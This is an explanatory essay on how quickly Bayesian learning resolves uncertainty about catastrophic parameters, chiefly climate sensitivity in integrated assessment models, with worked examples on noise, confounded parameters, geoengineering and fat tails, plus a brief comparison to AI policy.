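# How fast Bayesian learning resolves uncertainty about catastrophic risks

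## Learning, waiting and irreversible harm

Bayesian learning means revising probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Economists have used it since the 1990s to estimate how long it would take to find out how dangerous climate change is, and the same question now arises about advanced AI. In both cases, whether a course of action ends in disaster depends on an unknown quantity. Observations will reduce the uncertainty about it, though perhaps not soon, so a government has to choose between acting on what it knows and waiting for better evidence.

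Climate policy has the longest record of this argument. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so emissions can't be quickly reversed. Money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, describes how a country could regret either choice. It may pay for strict cuts and then learn that the climate is less sensitive than it feared, or it may hold back and learn that the damage is far worse. In AI policy, the same problem is called the “evidence dilemma”. As Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* summarises it, governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while those that act without a firm technical understanding risk designing their measures badly.

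### Two meanings of waiting

In climate policy, waiting usually means delaying emission cuts while emissions continue. For AI, it can similarly mean that a government delays regulation while companies build and release more capable systems. But it can also mean delaying the development of those systems until there is evidence that it is safe. The risky activity then stops or slows, and society gives up its benefits in the meantime.

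Slow learning strengthens the case for cutting emissions now, but it weakens the case for pausing a risky activity in order to learn whether it is safe. Suppose the decisive evidence will take eighty years. A government that delays emission cuts until then is exposed to the risk throughout, while the gases accumulate. A government that pauses the risky activity avoids its danger for those eighty years but forgoes its benefits. (A government might also stop an activity because it already thinks the danger too great, in which case the learning time hardly matters.) If the evidence needs only five years, both delaying the cuts and pausing the activity look more tolerable.

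The source of the evidence also matters. Some evidence arrives as time passes, such as another year of thermometer readings or the results of other people's research, and relying on it is called learning by waiting. Other evidence arrives only as people scale up the risky activity, which is learning by doing. If most evidence about the dangers of AI is of this second kind, pausing development would also cut off the evidence needed to decide when to end the pause.

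### Bayes' rule

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a chance of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the learner's belief before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is her belief after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

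Suppose an inspector gives a new industrial process a 10% chance of being dangerous. A trial run produces a warning sign in 60% of dangerous processes and 20% of safe ones. If she sees the sign, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of danger go from 1:9 to 3:9 and her probability of danger rises to 25%. If she does not see it, the ratio is 40%/80%, or 0.5, and her probability falls to about 5.3%. If the sign were equally common in dangerous and safe processes, the ratio would be 1 and the trial would leave her probability at 10%.

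Before the trial, the inspector can calculate the average of her possible posteriors. She has a 24% chance of seeing the sign, so the average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%, which is her prior. The same holds for any trial she could devise. Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian learning*, call this the martingale property of beliefs. If she expected the evidence to make her more worried on average, she would already have reason to be more worried.

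The property concerns only the average. Lewis (2023) makes this point in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, against people who treat steady drift in a forecast as a sign of bad reasoning. The inspector can predict the likely direction of her belief, because it will fall with a probability of 76%, but the less likely rise is large enough to offset this. Lewis's main case is a forecast of whether something that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a set date. The forecast falls a little each day that nothing happens and very occasionally jumps. A comment on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies this to AI. Someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years and zero afterwards, would lower that figure by about a tenth of a percentage point in an average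 quiet week, and would revise it sharply only if the catastrophe happened.

A Bayesian can, however, expect to become less uncertain. For a yes-or-no question, a common measure of uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes". It is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. The inspector's uncertainty starts at 0.09. It would rise to 0.19 if she saw the warning sign and fall to 0.05 if she didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.083. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that this expected drop always equals the expected squared change in the belief, which is about 0.007 here. Because squares cannot be negative, expected uncertainty cannot rise.

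A single result can still raise uncertainty, as the warning sign does. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, argue that better knowledge in climate science was prone to increase uncertainty. This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over all the results the learner thinks possible, weighted by her prior. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the actual result will reduce uncertainty, and its average may not hold if her prior was badly wrong. Real people also don't follow Bayesian updating exactly. Augenblick and Rabin found that more than three thousand people's forecasts of geopolitical events moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. A learning time computed for an ideal Bayesian is therefore a poor guide to when an actual government will make up its mind.

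Many unknowns are quantities rather than yes-or-no questions. A belief about a quantity is a distribution, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out it is. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, is more convenient because precisions add when the prior and the errors are normal (bell-shaped) and independent. Suppose a learner's prior for a temperature has a mean of 3 degrees and a variance of 1, and an instrument whose errors have a variance of 4 reads 5 degrees. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the posterior has a precision of 1.25 and a variance of 0.8. Its mean is the average of 3 and 5 weighted by those precisions, 3.4 degrees. Baley and Veldkamp add that precision does not always grow this way in other settings, such as when someone is learning a proportion.

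### Catastrophic parameters and fat tails

A catastrophic parameter is an unknown quantity that determines how likely or severe a catastrophe is. The best-studied example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a sustained doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) start from a prior centred on 2.76°C, with a 95% range from about 1°C (benign) to about 7°C (disastrous).

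Another example is a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is a little under 10%. At 1% a year, it is 63%. Each year's temperature provides new evidence about climate sensitivity, but most years pass without a catastrophe, and such a year provides little evidence about the hazard rate because it is almost as probable at 1% as at 0.1%.

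Much of the concern over climate sensitivity is about the upper end of its distribution. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that raising a threshold from 5 to 10 cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter. Raising it again from 10 to 20 would cut the remaining chance to a sixteenth if the tail is exponential, but only to a quarter if the tail falls as one over the square of the threshold. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, use a stricter definition that admits only polynomial tails, like the second one here. They put the probability of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean at 0.13% under a normal distribution and 1.5% under one typical fat-tailed distribution. When a tail is fat, past extremes are also a poor guide to future ones. The record for hurricane intensity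 has risen by about 1% at a time, but among the costliest hurricanes since 1980, the second caused 44% more damage than the third.

### Integrated assessment models

Most published learning times for climate come from integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate to compute the best policy. In Kelly and Tan's version, production causes emissions, emissions add to the stock of greenhouse gases, the stock warms the planet, and warming reduces production. Random weather adds noise to the temperature record. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and how much to emit to maximise people's welfare over time. The planner also updates its belief about climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule as each year's temperature comes in. The modellers can set the true sensitivity, run the model many times, and count the years until the planner has learned it.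 They also have to assume how much harm each degree of warming does, and as Conte and Kelly point out, there are almost no data on how economies fare after a warming of 7°C or more.

### Four measures of “resolved”

A learning time is the number of years until the learner passes some test of knowledge, and it means little unless the test is stated. At least four such tests are in use.

The simplest test is whether the variance has fallen far enough. This is the right test for a learner whose losses grow with the square of her error, since Baley and Veldkamp show that her unavoidable loss then equals the variance. Catastrophes do not fit that description well, because guessing two degrees too low may do far more harm than guessing two degrees too high. The test also has a technical problem, because according to Conte and Kelly, climate sensitivity has infinite variance unless one imposes an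 upper bound. Kelly and Tan avoid this problem by tracking the variance of the underlying climate feedback parameter.

Full learning, as Kelly and Tan define it, is a more demanding standard. The planner must be able to reject, with 95% confidence, every value more than 5% away from the true one. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, that means ruling out everything below 2.85°C and above 3.15°C.

One can also test only whether the learner has rejected the dangerous values, which is called tail learning. The cut-off for "dangerous" and the level of confidence required are both matters of judgement. Kelly and Tan set the cut-off 1.5°C above the current best estimate, so that about a sixth of the probability initially lies in the tail, and require 99% or 99.9% confidence.

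The final test is whether further evidence would still change the best policy. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) generalize this idea in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, where they count a measure of uncertainty as valid only if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem. For a government, this is arguably the test that matters, and the other three are proxies for it. Its drawback is that the answer depends on the particular decision and the values applied to it, so further evidence may stop affecting one government's best policy decades before it stops affecting another's, even if both have the same data.

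How long learning takes depends heavily on the test used. In Kelly and Tan's model, full learning takes about eighty years on average, but the planner typically rejects the tail and settles on a nearly optimal policy within two decades. The tests also give different answers for a hazard rate. If the rate were 10% a year, the probability of thirty consecutive quiet years would be only 4%, so such a record is good evidence against a rate that high. But it barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

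### Whether the prospect of learning changes today's choice

Webster compared the best first decision when the uncertainty will be resolved before the next decision with the best one when it will not, and found that the prospect of learning can make today's policy stricter or looser. That prospect matters only if today's action changes the marginal costs or damages of later choices, meaning the cost of avoiding the next tonne or the harm from emitting it. The journal version, *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy* (Webster, 2002), states the same condition.

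The direction of the effect in practice depends on the model. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, find that a decision maker who can learn makes less effort to cut emissions than one who cannot. *Learning and climate change*, an overview of research, reports a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not support postponing cuts today. These findings are compatible because a planner who expects to learn can make smaller cuts now without postponing them altogether. In Kelly and Tan's model, uncertainty without learning lowers the best initial emissions by 38% compared with those for a planner who knows the true sensitivity. With learning, the reduction is still 19%.

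## How noise sets the time needed to learn

How much a planner can rely on future learning depends on how soon it comes. In climate models, learning is slow mainly because of the weather. A single hot year may mean that the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, or only that the weather was unusual. Over many years the weather roughly averages out, while the effect of carbon dioxide does not. The number of years the planner needs to measure that effect depends on how large the weather noise is compared with it.

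### What one year adds

Kelly and Tan describe the climate with a single equation:

T(t) = b1·T(t−1) + b2·log2(M/M0) + noise

Here T(t) is the global temperature in year t, in degrees above its preindustrial level. M is the stock of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and M0 is the preindustrial stock, so log2(M/M0) is 0 if the stock has not changed and 1 if it has doubled. b2 is the warming that a doubled stock adds each year, and b1 is the share of last year's warming that carries over into this year. A higher b1 therefore raises the equilibrium climate sensitivity, b2/(1 − b1), which is the total warming at which the temperature levels off if the stock stays doubled. The planner knows that b2 is about 0.97 but has to learn b1, which it first estimates at 0.65.

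Each year, the planner subtracts the known carbon term from the temperature it observes. What remains is b1·T(t−1) plus the weather, so dividing by T(t−1) gives a noisy reading of b1. The error in this reading is the weather noise divided by last year's temperature. The same amount of weather therefore blurs the reading less on a warmer planet. The precision of the reading is the squared temperature divided by the variance of the noise, and since precisions add, Bayes' rule becomes:

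new precision of b1 = old precision + T(t−1)² / noise variance

The new estimate of b1 is again the precision-weighted average of the old estimate and the reading.

An unusually hot or cold year may push the planner's estimate in the wrong direction, but it cannot leave the planner more uncertain, as the warning sign could leave the inspector. The precision rises by the same amount whatever the temperature. The formula assumes that the planner knows how variable the weather is and that each year's noise is independent of the next year's. If the noise persisted from year to year, ten readings would contain less information than the formula implies.

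### A ten-year illustration

This example takes its starting uncertainty and its noise from Kelly and Tan, but holds the temperature at 0.8°C to keep the arithmetic simple. The prior standard deviation of b1 is 0.13, which is a precision of about 59. The weather has a standard deviation of 0.11°C, so each year of data adds 0.8²/0.11², or about 53, to the precision. One year therefore adds nearly as much precision as the planner had at the start. After ten years the precision is about 588 and the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.041. If the estimate is still 0.65, the planner's 95% range for climate sensitivity runs from about 2.2°C to 3.6°C.

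Ten years of learning also removes most of the error in a bad first guess, because the prior then has a weight of only about 10% in the estimate. If the true b1 were 0.75, a planner that began at 0.65 would on average have reached 0.74.

After that, progress slows. The first halving of the standard deviation takes a little over three years, the second another 13, and the third another 54, because each halving requires four times as much added precision as the one before and each year adds the same amount. For full learning when the true sensitivity is 2.76°C, the planner must estimate b1 to within about 0.017 to meet the 5% requirement, which needs a standard deviation of about 0.01. At a constant 0.8°C, that would take around 180 years. The average in Kelly and Tan's simulations for this true value is 64 years, because the planet warms and later years add more precision than early ones.

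The time needed to learn rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the signal. If the temperature were 1.6°C instead of 0.8°C, the planner would reach a standard deviation of 0.041 in two and a half years rather than ten. At 0.8°C with twice the noise, the planner would need forty years.

### Kelly and Kolstad's ninety years

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, made the first well-known estimate of how long it takes to resolve uncertainties about climate change. They showed mathematically that the expected learning time depends on the variance of the weather shocks and on the emissions policy. They then placed the learner in an integrated assessment model, where learning took more than 90 years on average. By their account, this was far longer than people expected at the time.

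Later papers disagree about what the planner was learning. Kelly and Tan say it was the heat capacity of the ocean. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) say in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation* that it was the forcing parameter, which measures how strongly greenhouse gases trap heat. Kelly is an author of all three papers, so neither description is easy to dismiss. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because b2 in the one-equation model is the forcing parameter divided by the heat capacity, and uncertainty about either one makes b2 uncertain (the heat capacity also affects b1). On both accounts, the planner did not know how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases would cause.

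Kelly and Kolstad used a strict test for complete learning. As Hwang, Tol and Hofkes explain in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, the planner's estimate had to be statistically close to the true value, for example at the 5% significance level. Kelly and Tan likewise compare the 90 years with their own time for full learning. The 90 years is therefore the time needed to find the exact value, not the time needed to rule out disastrous values.

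The figure is also based on only one kind of evidence, the yearly global temperature. Scientists also study clouds and ice, and reconstruct past climates. Hwang and colleagues mention that such research could sharpen the prior or add observations, which would shorten the wait. Kelly and Tan concede that research is another way to learn, but argue that the temperature data must eventually confirm whatever it finds. In their view, better science can improve the planner's prior, but the planner must still wait for more temperature data.

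Some of the paper's conclusions about policy have held up less well. Kelly and Kolstad found that a planner uncertain about the climate would cut emissions by an amount closer to what would be best if climate sensitivity were known to be low than if it were known to be high. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, find the opposite in a similar model. They suggest that their comparison is more symmetric and their computation more precise, and note that Kelly and Kolstad reported numerical difficulties.

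### A second unknown

The planner in Kelly and Kolstad's model had one thing to learn, but the planner in Leach's *The climate change learning curve* (2007) has two. He knows neither how strongly temperature responds to carbon (b2 in the one-equation model) nor how long a warm spell lasts once it has begun (b1). The 2004 working paper of the same name relates this problem to the public dispute over whether recent warmth is the result of carbon emissions or a long run of above-average years that began with chance shocks. With both parameters unknown, learning may take on the order of thousands of years.

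The reason is that the two parameters can offset each other. Suppose that last year was 0.8°C above the preindustrial level, and that greenhouse gases have risen by about a third, so that log2(M/M0) is 0.4. On one planet, b1 is 0.65 and b2 is 0.97. On another, b1 is 0.90 and b2 is 0.47, so carbon adds less warmth each year but the warmth lasts longer. The first planet has a climate sensitivity of 2.8°C and the second 4.7°C, but the equation predicts 0.91°C for this year on both. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 whatever temperature is measured, so this year's measurement doesn't help the learner tell them apart.

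More years of data help only to the extent that temperature and the carbon term stop moving together. If the two kept the same ratio, the learner could tell the two planets apart only by what happens after an unusually hot or cold year. The first planet keeps 65% of the extra warmth in the following year, and the second keeps 90%. Such swings are small, so they provide little information. A rough calculation, which is not Leach's, repeats the ten-year illustration but assumes that the planner starts with no idea of b2 and that temperatures depart from a fixed ratio to the carbon term only through weather. Each year then adds about 1.7 to the precision of b1 instead of 53, and getting the standard deviation down to 0.041 takes around three hundred years rather than ten.

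The planner soon learns the combination of b1 and b2 that the trend reveals, and can use it to forecast the next few years quite well. But the planner remains unsure how much of the warmth comes from carbon and how long it will last, which matter more for the distant future. Statisticians call parameters like these confounded, and the usual remedy is to find data in which the two causes move separately. A large volcanic eruption provides such data because it cools the planet abruptly while greenhouse gases stay almost the same. The speed of the recovery is evidence about b1.

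Leach's result suggests that learning times calculated with a single unknown, such as Kelly and Tan's, may be too short. Kelly and Tan accept that several simultaneous uncertainties generally slow learning, but say it is unclear how much this would slow the rejection of the dangerous upper values. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own model. However, the "thousands of years" figure applies to a learner that has only the temperature record and its prior. Outside evidence about either parameter would help the learner estimate the other.

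### How much noise there is, and what it costs to reduce it

Learning time depends heavily on noise, and published models assume very different amounts of it. Kelly and Tan use a standard deviation of 0.11°C (a variance of 0.012), which they say they took from Leach. Jensen and Traeger say that Leach, like Kelly and Kolstad, used a variance of 0.1, about eight times as large. These accounts of Leach conflict, possibly because one of them treats a standard deviation as a variance. Jensen and Traeger themselves estimate a variance of 0.042 from 109 years of temperatures averaged over 174 countries. Their estimate may be higher than Kelly and Tan's figure because an average over countries leaves out most of the ocean, where temperatures vary less. The table below applies each value to the ten-year illustration, with only b1 unknown and the temperature again at 0.8°C.

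| Noise variance | Source | Standard deviation of b1 after ten years | Years until it reaches 0.041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | Kelly and Tan | 0.041 | 10 |
| 0.042 | Jensen and Traeger, own estimate | 0.069 | 35 |
| 0.1 | Jensen and Traeger, on earlier models | 0.090 | 83 |
| 0.7 | Jensen and Traeger, high-noise case | 0.121 | about 580 |

Jensen and Traeger chose the last value because it prevents almost all learning. In their simulations with that much noise, a planner whose expectations come true every year is only slightly more confident after a century. Even at a variance of 0.042, they find that a planner whose first estimate of climate sensitivity is wrong by one degree takes a long time to correct it.

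Part of the noise comes from the instruments rather than the weather, and a government can pay to reduce that part. Hwang and colleagues put the standard deviation of the total noise at 0.10°C, with 0.08°C from natural variability and 0.06°C from errors in measurement and coverage (the variances add). They assume that the variance of the measurement errors is inversely proportional to the number of instruments. A planner in their model can therefore spend money on weather stations, ships' instruments and ocean buoys as well as on cutting emissions.

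The test of learning is whether the standard deviation of climate sensitivity, divided by its mean, has halved. This takes 51 years with the existing instruments and 45 with the best level of spending on instruments. The improvement is small partly because perfect instruments would remove only 36% of the noise variance, and the rest comes from the variability of the weather itself. The planet is also warming, so much of the useful information arrives in the later years however good the instruments are, and more accurate measurements in the early years don't shorten the time by much.

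Even so, the planner finds the spending worthwhile. It invests about $340 billion in the first year and then cuts back sharply. By comparison, the world spent about $450 million on running its temperature instruments in 2005. The planner's exact sum is unreliable because it depends on a ceiling that Hwang and colleagues impose. They assume that the planner stops investing once the remaining measurement error is small enough, which caps spending at $341 billion in the main case. A stopping rule ten times stricter raises investment to $3.4 trillion, and one ten times looser lowers it to $34 billion. In all three cases, the planner spends far more than governments do now, because learning even a few years earlier is very valuable when the risk has a fat tail.

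### Emissions as an experiment

The other way to learn faster is to make the signal stronger. Kelly and Kolstad proved that stricter climate policies slow learning in their model, because less warming is harder to distinguish from the weather's variability. This creates a trade-off between controlling emissions and gaining information. Learning from the temperature record is therefore partly learning by doing, since the record becomes more informative as people warm the planet more.

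In principle, a planner might emit more to find out sooner how dangerous emissions are. Jensen and Traeger read Leach as suggesting that a planner may cut emissions less for this reason, but they conclude that it should not raise emissions to learn faster. In their model, the best cut in 2014 emissions is 17.8% when the noise variance is 0.042 and 18% when it is 0.2, so a large change in the speed of learning hardly alters what the planner does today. In later work, they qualify the wider claim that learning makes little difference to policy. They show that two similar-looking ways of modelling learning can lead to very different risk premiums. A shrinking variance lowers the premium, while the prospect of revising the estimate itself raises it.

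The extra emissions would also do little to speed up learning from the temperature record over the next decade or so. In Kelly and Tan's model, a planner that cares more about the future starts with emissions about 40% lower. Ten years later, its 95% range for climate sensitivity is 0.94°C wide, compared with 0.91°C for the planner that emitted more. Greenhouse gases have built up over centuries, so even a large change in one year's emissions changes the total only slightly. Kelly and colleagues calculate that ending all emissions for a year would lower the heating term in their temperature equation only from 0.547 to 0.530.

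### Why solar geoengineering can slow learning

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet directly, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. Nobody knows exactly how well it would work. Kelly and colleagues modelled its deployment and found that any realistic amount would slow learning, both about how well geoengineering works and about how sensitive the climate is. Before modelling it, they had expected that deploying a little would help show how well it works.

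Their planner has two unknowns, and its evidence each year is the temperature after subtracting everything it already knows about:

remainder = b1·T − φ·F·g + noise

As before, b1·T is the warming carried over from the previous year. F is the heating from greenhouse gases, g is the amount of geoengineering, and φ is its effectiveness, the fraction of the heating that one unit of g removes. A small deployment leaves less warming, which is harder to distinguish from the weather. A very large deployment would cause strong cooling instead, and the planner could be confident that the particles had caused it because ordinary weather could not cool the planet so much.

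Geoengineering also makes b1 harder to learn because it adds a third possible explanation for an unusually warm year. Besides strong feedbacks or chance, the cause may be that the particles worked less well than expected. The same difficulty in separating causes slows learning in Leach's model, but here the planner creates it by using geoengineering.

Only very large deployments speed up learning. One unit of g is about 5 megatonnes of sulphur. At Kelly and colleagues' starting values, more geoengineering helps the planner learn its effectiveness only above 7.3 units, or about 37 megatonnes. For comparison, they put the Mount Pinatubo eruption at 20 megatonnes. More geoengineering also helps the planner learn b1 only above 114 units, or about 570 megatonnes. Between these two levels, it gives the planner more information about its effectiveness but less about b1. Kelly and colleagues prove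 that this trade-off is worthwhile for a small increase in that range, because the planner can then predict temperature more accurately.

The lower threshold depends on Kelly and colleagues' assumption that the errors in the planner's starting beliefs about the two unknowns are correlated. A planner that overestimates the carried-over warming then tends to overestimate the cooling too. This makes sense if both beliefs come from past temperatures in which the two effects partly cancelled out. If the errors were unrelated, the formula would give a lower threshold of zero, and even a small deployment would improve the estimate of effectiveness, though it would still slow learning about b1.

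Abatement slowed learning in Kelly and Kolstad's model, but in this one it speeds learning about both unknowns as long as geoengineering stays below the lower threshold, because cutting emissions leaves less heating for geoengineering to offset. It does so only slightly. With a small amount of geoengineering in place, a year of complete abatement, compared with none, lowers the variance of each unknown by less than a hundredth of one percent.

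The planner still chooses some geoengineering because it cools the planet cheaply, even though it slows learning. These results apply to deployment across the whole planet. Kelly and colleagues do not model laboratory work or small local releases, from which researchers might learn a good deal about how the particles behave. But they add that laboratory predictions would ultimately need testing in the open atmosphere, where the weather would again make the effects harder to detect.

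## Why small uncertainty about feedbacks leaves a fat tail

A planner that has learned b1 fairly well may still know little about how much the planet will warm. In Kelly and Tan's equation, climate sensitivity is b2/(1 − b1). As b1 rises towards 1, the denominator shrinks, so a small error in b1 can become a large error in predicted warming. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used an equation of the same form to explain why thirty years of research had barely narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. They expected further research on climate processes to narrow it only slightly.

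### From feedback to warming

Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and warming also changes clouds and melts ice that reflects sunlight. The feedback factor, f, is the amount of further warming that each degree of warming causes. If f is 0.65, the initial 1.2°C causes another 0.78°C, which causes another 0.51°C, and so on. Each addition is smaller than the last, and the total warming is about 3.4°C.

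The same total follows from a single equation. The final warming, ΔT, is the initial 1.2°C plus the part that the feedbacks add, which is f times ΔT:

ΔT = 1.2 + f·ΔT

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The factor 1/(1 − f) is the gain, about 2.9 when f is 0.65. If f is 1 or more, each round of warming is at least as large as the one before, and the equation has no new equilibrium.

The total f is the sum of the separate feedbacks. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker use, water vapour contributes 0.31 (including a related change in how temperature falls with height), clouds 0.22, and the reflectivity of ice and snow 0.09. The models disagree most about clouds, with a standard deviation of 0.12, against 0.04 for water vapour and 0.02 for ice and snow. If these errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of f is about 0.13 and clouds account for almost 90% of the variance.

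How much an error in f matters depends on how high f already is. For small errors, Roe and Baker give the rule:

error in gain ≈ gain² × error in f

The slope of the gain, 1/(1 − f), is 1/(1 − f)², so an error in f matters more when f is larger. At f = 0.65 the slope is about 8, so misjudging f by 0.01 shifts the predicted warming by about 0.1°C. The same error would shift it by 0.03°C at f = 0.4 and by 0.3°C at f = 0.8.

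When errors in f are larger, an increase raises the warming much more than an equal decrease lowers it. Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, which were also the planner's starting values for b1. The warming is 2.5°C if f is one standard deviation below the estimate and 5.5°C if it is one above. At two standard deviations, it is 2.0°C and 13.3°C. This makes low sensitivities much easier to rule out than high ones, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) noted when the paper appeared. With these values, the chance of less than 2°C is under 3%, but the chance of more than 4.5°C is 26%.

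### The shape of the tail

If f has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability density of the warming is:

h(ΔT) = [1 / (s√(2π))] × exp(−½·((f* − m)/s)²) × 1.2/ΔT²

where f* = 1 − 1.2/ΔT

Here f* is the feedback factor that would produce a warming of ΔT. The first two parts of the formula together give the height of the bell curve at f*, which measures how plausible that feedback factor is.

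The last factor, 1.2/ΔT², converts a density for f into a density for warming by measuring how much f must change to add one more degree. Going from 3°C to 4°C requires f to rise from 0.60 to 0.70, but going from 9°C to 10°C requires a rise only from 0.867 to 0.880. A degree of warming at the high end therefore covers a much narrower slice of the bell curve for f, and that alone makes it less probable.

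The conversion also produces the fat tail. The normal distribution for f has thin tails, but dividing by 1 − f spreads the small probability near f = 1 over an unlimited range of temperatures. As ΔT grows, f* approaches 1 and the height of the bell curve at f* approaches a constant, so only the factor 1.2/ΔT² keeps falling. At high enough temperatures, doubling a threshold therefore only halves the chance of exceeding it. A distribution with a tail this fat has no finite mean, as Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) point out in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*.

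According to RealClimate, papers from the 1980s had already reached essentially the same result. Roe and Baker added a simple formula with only two parameters, which they could compare with published estimates. The formula closely matched results from climateprediction.net, a project that ran thousands of versions of a climate model, and it fitted several distributions that other researchers had obtained by quite different methods.

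### What better knowledge of f does to the tail

The table below applies the formula with a mean f of 0.65 and four standard deviations. It counts any f of 1 or more as warming of more than 8°C.

| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance of more than 8°C | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% | 2.5–5.6°C |
| 0.13 | 20% | 6% | 2.7–4.6°C |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 2.9–4.2°C |
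| 0.065 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.0–3.9°C |

Roe and Baker claim that narrowing the uncertainty in f steadily reduces the chance of extreme warming, which they illustrate with 8°C and above. But they say it hardly changes the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C, just above the usual range of estimates. In the table, halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 cuts the chance of more than 8°C from 16% to 2%, while the chance of 4.5–8°C stays at 18%.

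As f becomes better known, the probability between 4.5°C and 8°C stays the same because about 14 percentage points move into that range from above 8°C and about 14 points move out of it to below 4.5°C. The probability in that range starts to fall only when little remains above 8°C.

This result does not depend on absurdly high temperatures. In the supplement to their paper, Roe and Baker exclude every value of f that would produce more than 8°C of warming and rescale the rest of the distribution. The chance of more than 5°C is then about 16% when the standard deviation of f is 0.20, 15% when it is 0.13 and 12% when it is 0.10.

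The calculation shows how uncertainty about f translates into uncertainty about warming. Roe and Baker choose different standard deviations for f and compare the results. They do not simulate a Bayesian learning over time, so their paper does not estimate how long learning takes. The number of years of temperature data needed to move from one row of the table to the next depends on the noise and the updating formula.

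The supplement shows that the density formula is also the Bayesian posterior of someone who initially considers all values of f equally likely and then receives one noisy measurement of f. Someone who instead starts by considering all values of warming equally likely would end up with an even fatter tail, because that prior gives the step from 9°C to 10°C as much weight as the step from 3°C to 4°C, although the higher step covers less than a seventh as much of the range of f.

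### Whether the range shrinks

Roe and Baker wrote that better knowledge of the underlying processes has relatively little effect on the breadth of the whole distribution, which is a broader conclusion than the 4.5–8°C result supports. Hannart and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on measuring uncertainty in f by its standard deviation but uncertainty in warming by the chance that it falls within a fixed interval.

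The chance of landing in a fixed interval above the centre is a poor measure of spread. It is zero when the value is known exactly. As the spread grows, the chance rises to a peak, then falls back towards zero as the probability is scattered over a wider range. Near the peak, changing the spread makes little difference to the chance, whichever interval is chosen. Hannart and colleagues conclude that this insensitivity is a mathematical artefact that has nothing to do with climate.

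With an ordinary measure of spread, the picture changes. For small errors, the spread of warming is proportional to the spread of f:

spread of warming ≈ 1.2/(1 − f)² × spread of f

At f = 0.65 the multiplier is 9.8. When the spread of f is larger, halving the uncertainty about f usually more than halves the uncertainty about warming, because 1/(1 − f) is curved. The last column of the table shows this. When the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.065, the width of the middle half falls from 1.8°C to 0.9°C.

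The same table supports both sides. Hannart and colleagues are right that the range narrows, but they also reproduced the stable 18–20% chance of 4.5–8°C and accept that strong feedbacks amplify errors. They allow that this chance may matter in practice. It does matter to a government, because damage depends on how hot the planet gets, not on the width of a distribution. Reducing the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.10 lowers the total chance of more than 4.5°C from 26% to 20%, which is some progress, but a government that fears such warming would still have reason to worry.

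The two sides also disagree about how uncertain f was at the time. Hannart and colleagues put its standard deviation at about 0.09, low enough that the chance of 4.5–8°C had started to fall. Roe and Baker had derived 0.13 from one of the same studies of climate models.

### Whether the equation holds near f = 1

The equation assumes that f stays the same however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argue that this assumption fails just where the fat tail comes from. They restore a term that Roe and Baker had left out, which depends on the square of the warming. With rounded values for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the equation becomes:

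4 = (1 − f)·ΔT/0.3 + a·ΔT²

The 4 is the extra heating in watts per square metre, and 0.3 is the warming in degrees that each extra watt would cause without feedbacks. The constant a measures how quickly the feedbacks weaken as the planet warms. If a is zero, the equation reduces to ΔT = 1.2/(1 − f). If a is positive, the other term vanishes as f approaches 1 and leaves only the squared term, so the warming at f = 1 is finite and equals √(4/a).

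Zaliapin and Ghil conclude that the skew rapidly disappears once the feedbacks are nonlinear. In their view, a small disturbance can produce a very large response only near a tipping point, where the climate jumps from one stable state to another. Their simple model has such a point on the cold side, where a drop of about 10% in sunlight would freeze the planet over.

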